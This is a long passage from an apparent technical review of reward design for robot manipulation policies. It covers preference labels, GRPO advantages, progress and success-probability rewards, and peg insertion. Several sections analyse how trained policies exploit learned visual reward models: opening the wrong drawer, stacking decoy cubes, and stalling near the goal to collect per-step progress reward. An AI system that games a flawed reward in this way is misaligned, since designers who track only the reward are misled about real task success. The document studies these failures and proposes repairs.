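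L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss is close to zero if A scores far above B, and it grows as A falls below B. A tie can count as half a preference in each direction, and the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal.

Suppose a judge sees a gentle insertion, a forced insertion and a failed attempt, and prefers each insertion to the failure. The table gives the total loss for three sets of scores, first with only those two preference labels and then with a third label comparing the insertions.

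| Scores: gentle, forced, failed | Two labels only | Plus "tie" | Plus "gentle is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5, 8, 0 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 3.06 |
| 8, 5, 0 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 0.06 |

With two labels, all three sets of scores fit almost perfectly, so the labels don't determine which insertion should score higher. The reward model may still score one higher because it looks more like other successful videos, but no label corrects the order if it is wrong. Labeling the insertions a tie pushes their scores together, and only the direct comparison trains the model to score the gentle insertion higher.

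Forcing judges to choose between two successful attempts does not necessarily help. If they see no difference and choose at random, they will pick each attempt about half the time, which has the same effect as a tie.

### How software labels a million videos

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos of robots and people. The model, Robometer, which Liu and colleagues include in their comparison, learns to estimate progress and success at each frame of a video and to predict which of two videos better fulfils a written instruction.

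The progress labels already treat successes alike. In a complete demonstration, progress rises linearly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, however the robot moves, so a forceful demonstration gets the same labels as a gentle one.

For the comparisons, software builds pairs in three ways:

| Kind of pair | Preferred video | Rejected video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcome or progress | An expert demonstration, or the attempt that got further | A failure, or the attempt that got less far, with the same instruction |
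| Different task | A video that matches the instruction | A video of some other task |
| Rewound video | A clip of a demonstration played forwards | The same clip, partly or wholly reversed |

Under these rules, two full successes at the same task are never paired, because both have a progress of 1. The video of the wrong task may show flawless work, but the label depends only on whether the video matches the instruction.

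Training on rewound videos comes closest to scoring how a robot moves, because it teaches the model to lower the score when a robot undoes its own progress. This is useful when a robot drops what it is carrying. But a careful arm that touches the rim of a hole, backs off and corrects its angle can also look like a rewound video, so its estimated progress may dip briefly.

Robometer's comparison differs slightly from a Bradley–Terry model because a classifier takes both videos together and outputs one probability, instead of subtracting one score from another. The comparisons affect the progress estimates only through the parts of the network that the two tasks share. But the classifier depends on its labels just as a Bradley–Terry model does, and none of those labels rank successful attempts by how the robot carried them out.

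Models do learn the distinctions that the labels contain. Liang and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to test whether the model's final scores put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at a task in the right order. In scenes outside the training data, a model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The test did not cover how the model ranks one successful attempt against another.

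The missing comparisons between successful attempts matter more as robots improve. If a robot succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, a quarter of random pairs contain two successes. At a 90% success rate, the share rises to 81%. Labeling pairs by outcome would then leave most of the available pairs unused.

Robometer also uses only eight frames from each video in a pair, so that the classifier can't use length as a proxy for quality. Eight evenly spaced frames from a twenty-second attempt are almost three seconds apart, so a half-second shove has only about a one in six chance of appearing in any of them. When Robometer scores an attempt step by step, it always includes the current frame, so the shove could affect the score as it happens but not later scores. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling limits the model's memory of past events, and that the model cannot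 detect contact forces until they have a visible effect. They suggest training a separate output on safety labels.

### Rankings that include a cost for the path

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, tried to put safety and efficiency into automatic comparisons. Their method samples five attempts at a task, ranks them, and trains a VLA to favour the best over the worst. There is no separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry score comes from the policy itself:

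r(τ) = β log [π(τ) / π_ref(τ)]

Here π(τ) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to the actions in attempt τ, π_ref(τ) is the probability the original policy assigns to them, and β sets the scale. Training makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one.

To rank the attempts, a vision-language model first divides the task into stages. A language model then writes code that assigns each stage a cost, for example when the gripper comes too close to an obstacle. If C is the total cost, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the published formula and weights give

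R = 0.01 log π(τ) + 0.01 e⁻ᶜ + 2S

The cost term separates successes only slightly. If costs are never negative, it adds between 0 and 0.01, compared with 2 for success. The first term, which favours attempts that are already likely under the policy, can easily outweigh it. Suppose a gentle success has no cost and a log-probability of −40, while a forced success has a cost of 3 and a log-probability of −35. The forced attempt ranks higher, with a score of 1.65 against 1.61. Zhang and colleagues say that they chose the weights so that all three terms contribute comparably, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

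Pairing the best attempt with the worst also means that training rarely compares two successes. If any of the five attempts fails, a failure will nearly always rank last. The starting policy succeeded 45% of the time on familiar real-world tasks, so if attempts are independent, all five would succeed in only about 2% of groups. In groups with both successes and failures, the cost can still influence which success is preferred.

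The costs still affected the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues compared a version whose costs emphasised safety with one whose costs emphasised completing the task.

| Policy | Collision rate, real | Success rate, real | Collision rate, simulated | Success rate, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Task-completion costs | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |
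| Safety costs | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |

The safety version collided less often than the task-completion version but also succeeded somewhat less often. This is fairly good evidence that automatic rankings can reflect the path, though the real-world version learned from only 30 selected attempts. It is weaker evidence that the method teaches a robot to prefer gentle successes, because the collision rates cover all runs and some of the improvement may come from comparisons between failures. At a success rate of 28%, about a fifth of groups would contain no successes, so the success term could not affect their ranking.

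### Comparing each attempt with its group

Another common method compares each attempt with the average of a group. It is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The robot makes several attempts at the same task from the same start, and each attempt i receives a reward, rᵢ. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO-VLA*, give its advantage as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

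Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Guo and colleagues point out that every action in the attempt may get the same advantage, whether it was a careful grasp or a careless swing.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages in a group of eight depend only on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes in eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
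|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None |

If six attempts succeed, three gently and three by force, all six have an advantage of 0.58. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards stop changing the policy. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

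The training objective can even favour the faster of two successful attempts. The version that Guo and colleagues describe averages over the steps of each attempt before combining attempts. Each action in a 60-step forced insertion therefore gets 1.67 times the weight of an action in a 100-step gentle one, although both have the same advantage.

A designer can break the tie by making the reward also depend on how gently the robot succeeds. Suppose a gentle success earns 1, a forced success 0.9 and a failure 0. If all eight attempts succeed and half are forced, the advantages are 1 for gentle and −1 for forced, because dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference. But with three gentle successes, three forced ones and two failures, the advantages are about 0.70 for gentle, 0.45 for forced and −1.72 for failed attempts. Training then still reinforces forced insertions,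 though less strongly than gentle ones. Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies errors, so in a group of equally gentle successes, tiny random errors in the manner score would produce advantages as large as those from a real difference.

### Progress scores for failures only

GRPO with a binary reward gives a near miss the same reward as a hopeless attempt, so some methods add a progress score. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares failed attempts with the successes in the same training batch. A model pretrained on robot video converts each attempt into a list of numbers, and an algorithm finds clusters among the successes. Each failure gets a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for failures closer to the centre of a cluster.

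Every success still earns 1, so the added scores differentiate only among the failures. For example, if six attempts succeed and two fail with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the failures have advantages of −0.90 and −2.33, while all six successes have 0.54.

They may also spread whatever manner of success is already common. If most successes in a batch are forced, a forced near miss could look more like a success than a gentle near miss and receive a higher reward. The clustering reduces this risk by allowing for several kinds of success, but a rare gentle success may not form its own cluster.

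Fei and colleagues used the method to raise a policy's average success rate on the LIBERO household tasks from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. At 99.2%, if every attempt had the same chance of success, about 94% of groups of eight would contain only successes. The reward would then give almost no signal for improving how the robot does the task. Fei and colleagues give one reward per attempt because detailed hand-made rewards can lead a policy to a poor solution. But a single reward could still score successes differently, based on force or the order of actions.

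### What people can add

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which compares robot policies on real arms, collects judgements that could distinguish one successful attempt from another. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starts, without knowing which policies they were. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator gave both attempts a progress score from 0 to 100, chose a favourite by whatever criteria they liked, and explained the choice in writing.

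Two complete successes both get a progress score of 100, but the evaluator still has to choose between them. That choice can reflect a collision, a clumsy grasp or several failed tries that the progress score leaves out. It may also be nearly arbitrary, and the written explanation helps distinguish these cases.

Atreya and colleagues use the preferences to rank policies, using a version of Bradley–Terry that accounts for the difficulty of each task. They note that a very easy task may give little information because both policies do well. This makes sense if evaluators care mainly about success, but if they care about how the robot does the task, easy tasks may show this best because success no longer decides the comparison.

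Some of this information can be lost when another project reuses the data. Robometer's training set includes 12,379 attempts from *RoboArena*, and Liang and colleagues use the evaluators' scores as progress labels. A rule that builds preference pairs from these scores alone cannot include the evaluator's choice between two attempts that both scored 100.

Even when people compare successes, asking only for an overall preference can hide what they noticed. If ten people watch a fast, forced insertion and a slow, gentle one, they may all agree about which was faster and which was more careful, but five may value speed more and five may value care more. Their votes then split evenly because their priorities differ, and Bradley–Terry gives the two attempts equal scores even though everyone agrees about what happened.

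Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid this by asking for a separate preference on each quality. Annotators watch two full attempts and name the qualities in ordinary language, such as speed, smoothness or carefulness. The reward model takes a quality's name as input and learns a Bradley–Terry score for that quality. In the peg example, it could learn to score the forced insertion higher for speed and the gentle one higher for carefulness.

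The form of the reward also suits goals that depend on earlier events. For a quality l, the score of an attempt with observations o₁ to o_T is

r(τ, l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁ to o₂, l) + … + g(o₁ to o_T, l)

Each term in the reward depends on everything observed up to that point, not just the current image. This matters because Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can reproduce some orderings of trajectories. Showing annotators full attempts also helps, because a person watching the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used could not see whether the robot had done an earlier step in the right order.

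Torne and colleagues train the policy to reproduce recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores as extra inputs, rather than adding the scores into one reward. When the policy runs, they set these inputs to high scores. A user can change the inputs without retraining. In one simulated task, the training data contained fast attempts that put a nut on the left peg and slow attempts that put it on the right. The goal was to put it on the right peg quickly, which none of the initial data showed. A combination of scores too far from any in the data may not produce the intended behaviour.

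Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method outperformed sparse-reward and binary-preference methods by 38 percentage points. This large gain suggests that people can supply useful distinctions that a success label omits. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from doing the task in a better way rather than completing more of it. Annotators also gave several labels per pair instead of one, so some of the gain may come from having more labels.

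### Interventions as preferences

A person who takes over from a robot also expresses a preference, without comparing two finished attempts. When this happens, *OHP-RL* records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. Both actions belong to the same moment, so the comparison does not depend on whether the attempt later succeeds.

The policy then learns from the binary success reward and from an extra loss:

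β(s) × (distance from a to the preferred action − distance from a to the rejected action)

Here a is the action the policy currently chooses and β(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss moves the policy towards what the person did. In states where the person took over, training pushes β(s) towards σ(Q_person − Q_policy), where Q_person and Q_policy are the estimated future rewards after the person's action and the policy's action. In other states, it pushes β(s) towards zero.

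Q comes from the success reward, so it does not account for gentleness. With the earlier figures, the person's gentle action might have a Q of 0.37 and the policy's forceful one 0.55. The target weight is then σ(−0.18), or about 0.46, compared with 0.5 if the two were equal. If Q stays between 0 and 1, the target never falls below about 0.27. The person's preference therefore keeps some influence even when force earns more reward, though the success reward still favors the forceful action.

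In a bell-pressing task, *OHP-RL* shows that a policy trained without preferences from human corrections often moved sideways near the bell, while one trained with them came down from above. This is direct evidence that human corrections can change a robot's path. However, a sideways approach can tip the bell over, so the comparison does not separate a preference for how the robot moves from a preference for success.

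In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) also learn from interventions, but without pairs. Their program marks the ten actions before a person takes over as undesirable and the person's corrections as desirable. They argue that methods such as GRAPE are infeasible in the real world because these methods need several attempts under the same conditions. That seems too strong, since Zhang and colleagues ran five attempts at each of 15 real tasks. But the objection is fair for a robot at work, which can't easily restore a scene after each attempt.

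The drawback of learning from interventions is that the method treats the absence of an intervention as approval. The algorithm of Xia and colleagues labels an action desirable unless a takeover follows within ten steps. If the operator lets a forced insertion finish because the peg is going in, the algorithm labels the rough actions desirable. It also labels a mistake made thirty steps before a takeover as desirable, and harmless movements just before the takeover as undesirable.

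### Whether the labels or the method are at fault

Most of the problem comes from how designers make the labels. Bradley–Terry can rank a gentle success above a forced one as easily as it ranks a success above a failure, and GRPO can do the same if the reward accounts for how the robot performs the task. Successes tie in Robometer's comparisons and in SRPO because their rules give every success the same value. These rules are easy to apply to large datasets and reasonable while robots still fail often, but they become a poor choice once most attempts succeed and the remaining differences are in the path.

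Comparing successful attempts does not always require human judges. A program with access to a force log could pair an insertion that peaked at 6 newtons with one that peaked at 22, and label the first as better. The designer would only have to choose which measurement to compare, not a force limit or a penalty size.

Preference learning is limited because it must combine speed, care and anything else the judges value into a single score. Better labels also can't make up for missing observations. If a gentle insertion and a forced one produce the same eight frames of video, Robometer must give them the same score, even if every label in its training data ranks the gentle one higher.

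## What learned visual rewards score, and how policies exploit them

Cameras rarely show contact force, so a visual reward usually can't measure how hard a robot pushed a peg. But learned visual rewards also incorrectly score things the camera shows clearly, such as which of two drawers the robot opened. Training can make these errors more common, because the policy learns to do whatever scores well.

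### Success, progress and rubric scores

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, for each of three tasks: classifying success, estimating progress, and choosing which of two frames is closer to the goal.

Their progress labels are based on elapsed time, like Robometer's labels for complete demonstrations. They labelled eleven evenly spaced frames from each recorded attempt, so the middle frame gets 0.5 whether the robot has done half the task or is still reaching for the handle. The trained model's estimates were off by 0.30 on average. It matched the exact label 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Some of this error probably comes from the labels, since a single image often doesn't show how long the robot has been working.

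Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use a five-point rubric instead:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The model receives a video of the whole attempt, but every level of the rubric describes the final state. A forced peg insertion and a gentle one should therefore both score 5.

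Lee and colleagues had to create many of their own examples of failure, because most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations. They took up to 1,200 attempts from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, and gave each attempt a score of 5. They then cut some videos short to show only partial progress and paired others with new instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, counts as partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if it is to clean the pot. A vision-language model checked the new labels and rejected doubtful ones. The researchers took real failures from the *RoboArena* evaluations, which people had already scored.

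This produced 45,072 training examples. For the benchmark, people checked 2,831 further examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. The larger RoboReward model's performance was uneven, though, and it was off by 1.39 points on one dataset of a two-armed robot.

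Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on the *RoboArena* examples alone barely changed.

Lee and colleagues also used the larger model to train a real WidowX arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
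| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained with it. This is good evidence that very inaccurate reward models produce poor policies. But the comparison used one model at different stages of training, along with its untrained version, so the less accurate versions were probably worse in most respects. The result doesn't show whether average accuracy is enough to choose between two good models that make different mistakes.

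### Why rewards for progress add up to an end score

A progress model scores every frame, but whether it rewards the path depends on how the training program turns those scores into rewards.

One method rewards increases in estimated progress. If p_t is the estimate at step t, the reward for that step is p_{t+1} − p_t. Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate estimates cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the undiscounted return is p_T − p₀.

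Suppose a robot drops a peg halfway through and has to pick it up again, so its progress goes 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 1. Its rewards are the changes in progress, 0.4, 0.3, −0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. A robot that never drops the peg also earns a total of 1. Discounting would favour finishing faster rather than handling the peg carefully.

The result is different if the model uses the whole path to score the last frame. Suppose it detects that the peg scraped the workpiece and caps the attempt's later scores at 0.6. The rewards then add up to at most 0.6, even if the peg ends fully inserted. The intermediate scores still cancel, but p_T now depends on the path. The model would have to learn this from its labels, but labels based on timing give the last frame of every complete demonstration a 1.

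Potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential φ, would add the same terms to a separate task reward. It is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if φ has the same value at the end of every attempt, usually zero. When that value is zero, the added terms sum to −φ(s₀), which the robot can't influence.

A progress model doesn't meet this condition, because it scores a finished task higher than an unfinished one. If progress is the only reward, there is also no task reward for shaping to preserve, and the robot learns to maximise final progress. Setting the last score to zero would satisfy the condition, but every attempt from the same start would then have the same return, so the reward would not favour success. Progress can still be used as true shaping alongside a success reward and a force penalty, where it could speed up learning without changing the designer's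 balance between success and force.

### Paying a robot to wait

Another method uses the level of progress, p_t, as the reward at each step. These rewards don't cancel. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the task succeeds. A robot that advances steadily and inserts the peg in 40 steps earns 1/40 + 2/40 + … + 40/40 = 20.5. A robot that holds the peg just above the hole, at a progress of 0.8, for 100 steps earns 80, almost four times as much.

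The problem is smaller if every attempt lasts 100 steps and a robot keeps earning 1 per step after it finishes the task. The steady robot then earns 80.5.

*Large Reward Models* trains a policy on simulated tasks using the level of progress, updated every ten steps, as the reward. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for a policy trained with the simulator's own reward. We can't tell from these averages whether the robot ever stalled. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

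The model that compares two frames has a different loophole. It gives a reward of +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it is further away, regardless of how large the difference is. A robot that moves forward in nine small steps and slips back in one large step could get a total reward of 9 − 1 = 8, end where it began, and then repeat the cycle.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding delay by subtracting 1 from a score p_t between 0 and 1. Every step then carries a penalty of 1 − p_t. With the progress scores in the peg example, a robot at 0.8 would lose 0.2 for each step it waited, but it could finish in eight steps with a total penalty of 0.7. This works only if the score stays clearly below 1 until the task is complete. If the model scores a wrong result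 close to 1, the robot can stop there with almost no penalty.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied wrong results of this kind in *CRITICHACK*. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, while the drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, they counted the attempt as a wrong-object failure. They read the drawer positions from the simulator, so these counts did not depend on the reward model.

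They began with a policy trained on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on 5,040 attempts per run. The main reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success in the last of eight frames. As a control, other runs used the true final opening of the middle drawer, as a fraction of 54 mm. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

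| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increased in all five Robometer runs, so training would have seemed to be going well to anyone tracking only the success rate. In the control, the same training with the true drawer opening as the reward produced more successes and hardly any extra wrong-object failures, which shows that the task and learning algorithm weren't responsible for the increase in failures.

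Robometer recommends a different reward for training robots, but it had the same fault. This reward subtracts 1 per step, adds the model's progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Success rose by 5.7 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the test for ending an attempt was met in 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes.

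Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. The problem therefore carried over to a real robot, though its size there is uncertain. There were too few trials to show which reward produced more successes.

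### How an accurate model can hide the error

Robometer seemed accurate on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores give 0.5.

When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, it was .539, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of other kinds, such as opening nothing, and against these the AUROC was .914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average:

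(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

To test whether the drawer named in the instruction affected the scores, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When it named the top drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward did the same, averaging 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one on its five-point scale. Both models distinguished the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

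Robometer's training pairs include videos of other tasks, and RoboReward's data includes videos with altered instructions, so both models had examples of mismatched instructions. But these mismatches may have been too easy to detect. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have low average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true return falls far short of the best possible.

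Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores 990 of 1,000 attempts correctly but gives 1 instead of 0 to the ten that open the wrong drawer. Its average error is 0.01, yet a policy that always opens the wrong drawer would earn the maximum reward and never succeed. The error is small because wrong-drawer attempts are rare in the data, but training a policy on this reward can make them common. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is typical. In the drawer experiments, the policies exploited the reward model but still became more successful.

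### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain their results with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the starting policy produces attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), and the attempt earns reward r(τ), the best policy under the penalty produces it with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) × e^{r(τ)/β}

When β is large, the penalty is strong and the policy changes little. An outcome then becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average across all the attempts it competes with, even if successful attempts score higher.

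Suppose 20 out of 100 attempts succeed and score 0.7, 10 open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and 70 do nothing useful and score 0.1. The average is 0.27, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score above it. The table shows how the formula changes their shares, first with these scores and then with wrong-drawer attempts scoring 0.8 instead.

| β | Wrong drawer scores 0.6: success / wrong drawer | Wrong drawer scores 0.8: success / wrong drawer |
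|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% |
| 0.5 | 41% / 17% | 38% / 23% |
| 0.25 | 61% / 20% | 48% / 36% |
| 0.1 | 84% / 15% | 42% / 57% |
| 0.02 | More than 99% / less than 1% | 1% / 99% |

In both cases, the two outcomes become more common at first because they replace attempts that do nothing useful. Which one eventually dominates depends on which scores higher. A rising success rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe to optimise further.

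The main drawer experiments resemble the early rows. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The later rows resemble a more restricted experiment, in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered an unchanged policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

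The formula can only reweight attempts the starting policy already makes. Training can also create new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for fully trainable policies.

### Predicting the failure on a stacking task

A second task shows why the rule compares an outcome only with the attempts it competes with. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so if it learned to prefer one position, it would stack whichever cube was there. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target rather than with every other attempt.

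Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. With a nearly red decoy, the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks when the decoy was in that position and none when the target was there. When the target was in the first position and training alternated between a nearly red decoy and a blue one, Robometer scored the target far enough above the blue cube to change the prediction.

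| Target position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues made all three predictions before training. The first two rows are especially good evidence for the rule because the only difference between them is that the cubes have swapped places.

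Designers can also use the rule to test a reward before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The test's predictions were correct in all nine main studies, though Luo and colleagues made two of them only after training. The test can find only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

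### A repair, and what it leaves out

Wrong-object failures earn credit because the robot moved something that the instruction didn't name. Luo and colleagues remove this credit by editing the scene after each attempt. They copy the simulator's state, return every unnamed object to its starting position, render the eight frames again and give them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it began, so the robot seems to have achieved nothing.

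On the starting policy's attempts, the repaired reward gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.19, down from 0.61 and below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with it raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training with the true drawer opening as the reward. Wrong-object stacks disappeared in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials with the repaired reward, compared with 24.2% with the original.

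Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. The starting policy had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successful attempts, and training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

The repair requires no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore the scene. It also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot opens the middle drawer and also pulls out the upper one, the edited frames show only the middle drawer open, so the attempt can receive full reward no matter how far the upper drawer moved.

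If the robot opens both drawers, it has completed the task with a side effect. In a wrong-object failure, the requested drawer isn't open far enough, so the final state is wrong and an accurate success test would detect the failure. The table reports the two outcomes separately, in percentage points, over eight training runs per reward.

| Change after training | Robometer | True drawer opening |
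|---|---|---|
| Success without opening the upper drawer further | +4.8 | +10.8 |
| Success that also opens the upper drawer further | +5.1 | +3.7 |
| Wrong-object failure | +10.2 | +1.9 |
| Other failure | −20.1 | −16.4 |

About half of the extra successes under Robometer also opened the upper drawer further. The true-opening reward also increased successes with this side effect, because it measures only the middle drawer. The difference between the two rewards is within the margin of error. Replacing a bad visual reward with a perfect measurement of the requested result fixes the wrong-object failures but not necessarily the side effects.

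Even the side effect is visible in the final scene, so a designer could catch it by checking both drawers. If the robot opened the upper drawer and then closed it again, only the path would show the side effect. *CriticHack* is strong evidence that visual rewards can misjudge the end state, but it doesn't measure whether they can detect excessive force or a wrong order of steps.

### Estimating the probability of success

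Progress labels based on timing assume that a robot advances steadily, which is a poor description of failed attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues instead train a model called eVTA₀ to estimate the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed. If S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score at step t is

p_t = P(S = 1 | everything observed up to step t)

The probability of success should not rise or fall on average from one step to the next if the policy stays the same. Suppose a robot has just grasped a bowl, and 60% of attempts that look like this succeed. If the next moment is equally likely to raise the chance to 80% or lower it to 40%, the average is still 60%.

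The training method uses this property. The target for the last observation is the outcome, 0 or 1. The target for each earlier observation is the model's own estimate one step later, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back through the attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure recovers the true probabilities. The real model falls short of the ideal because it uses only five recent observations and its training gives some failures a target above zero if they resemble successes, so its scores aren't strictly probabilities.

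The method needs only attempts with known outcomes, not demonstrations or progress labels. In one example, the score rises when the robot lifts a bowl, then falls when the bowl becomes unstable and tips over. A progress model could learn the same pattern, but not from successful demonstrations labeled by timing.

Wu and colleagues used 6,400 simulated attempts to train policies with several rewards. On the LIBERO-Long tasks, eVTA₀ raised success by 10.8 percentage points, while a binary success reward lowered it by 1.4 points and Robometer lowered it by 13.8. eVTA₀'s advantage may come partly from its training data, which included 1,600 policy attempts on the same benchmark. On the drawer task, however, Robometer raised success by about ten points, so its usefulness depends heavily on the task and training setup.

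The probabilities depend on the policy as well as the scene. A skilled robot is more likely than a clumsy one to succeed from an awkward grasp, so the scores go out of date as the policy improves. Wu and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on new attempts. On two real tasks, this raised overall success by 20 to 26 points over the starting policy, and by 8 to 12 points over a policy trained with a fixed reward model that had learned from the same data.

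Success probability doesn't solve the problem of the forced peg. If forcing succeeds 95% of the time and a gentle approach succeeds 80% of the time, an accurate model will score the forced attempt higher. A designer could redefine success so that S is 1 only if the peg goes in and the force never exceeds 15 newtons. The model would then estimate the probability of a safe success, but it would need force readings as well as images. It would also need a memory longer than five observations, because a hard push early in the attempt would still have to lower the score at the end.

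## Peg insertion as a worked case

Researchers have used sparse rewards, distance rewards, learned progress scores and force penalties to train robots in peg insertion, which makes the task useful for comparing what these rewards achieve.

The end state of peg insertion is easy to define. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng et al., 2026) counts an insertion as successful when the object reaches a set depth with the right alignment. Reaching that state is hard because the fit is tight. The paper's test parts have clearances from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. At the smallest clearances, a small error in the estimated hole position can make the peg hit the rim or jam. If the arm then keeps moving towards its target, the contact force rises.

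A robot that starts with random movements will almost never earn a success reward. If an arm lowers a correctly angled peg at a random point in a square 40 mm wide, and the peg's centre must be within 0.1 mm of the hole's centre, the chance of success is about 1 in 50,000. If it must be within 0.02 mm, the chance is about 1 in 1.3 million. Sliding the peg around on the surface improves these odds, but not enough to make success common. The arm in *What, not how* took nearly five days to make its first insertion, even with extra rewards for simpler skills.

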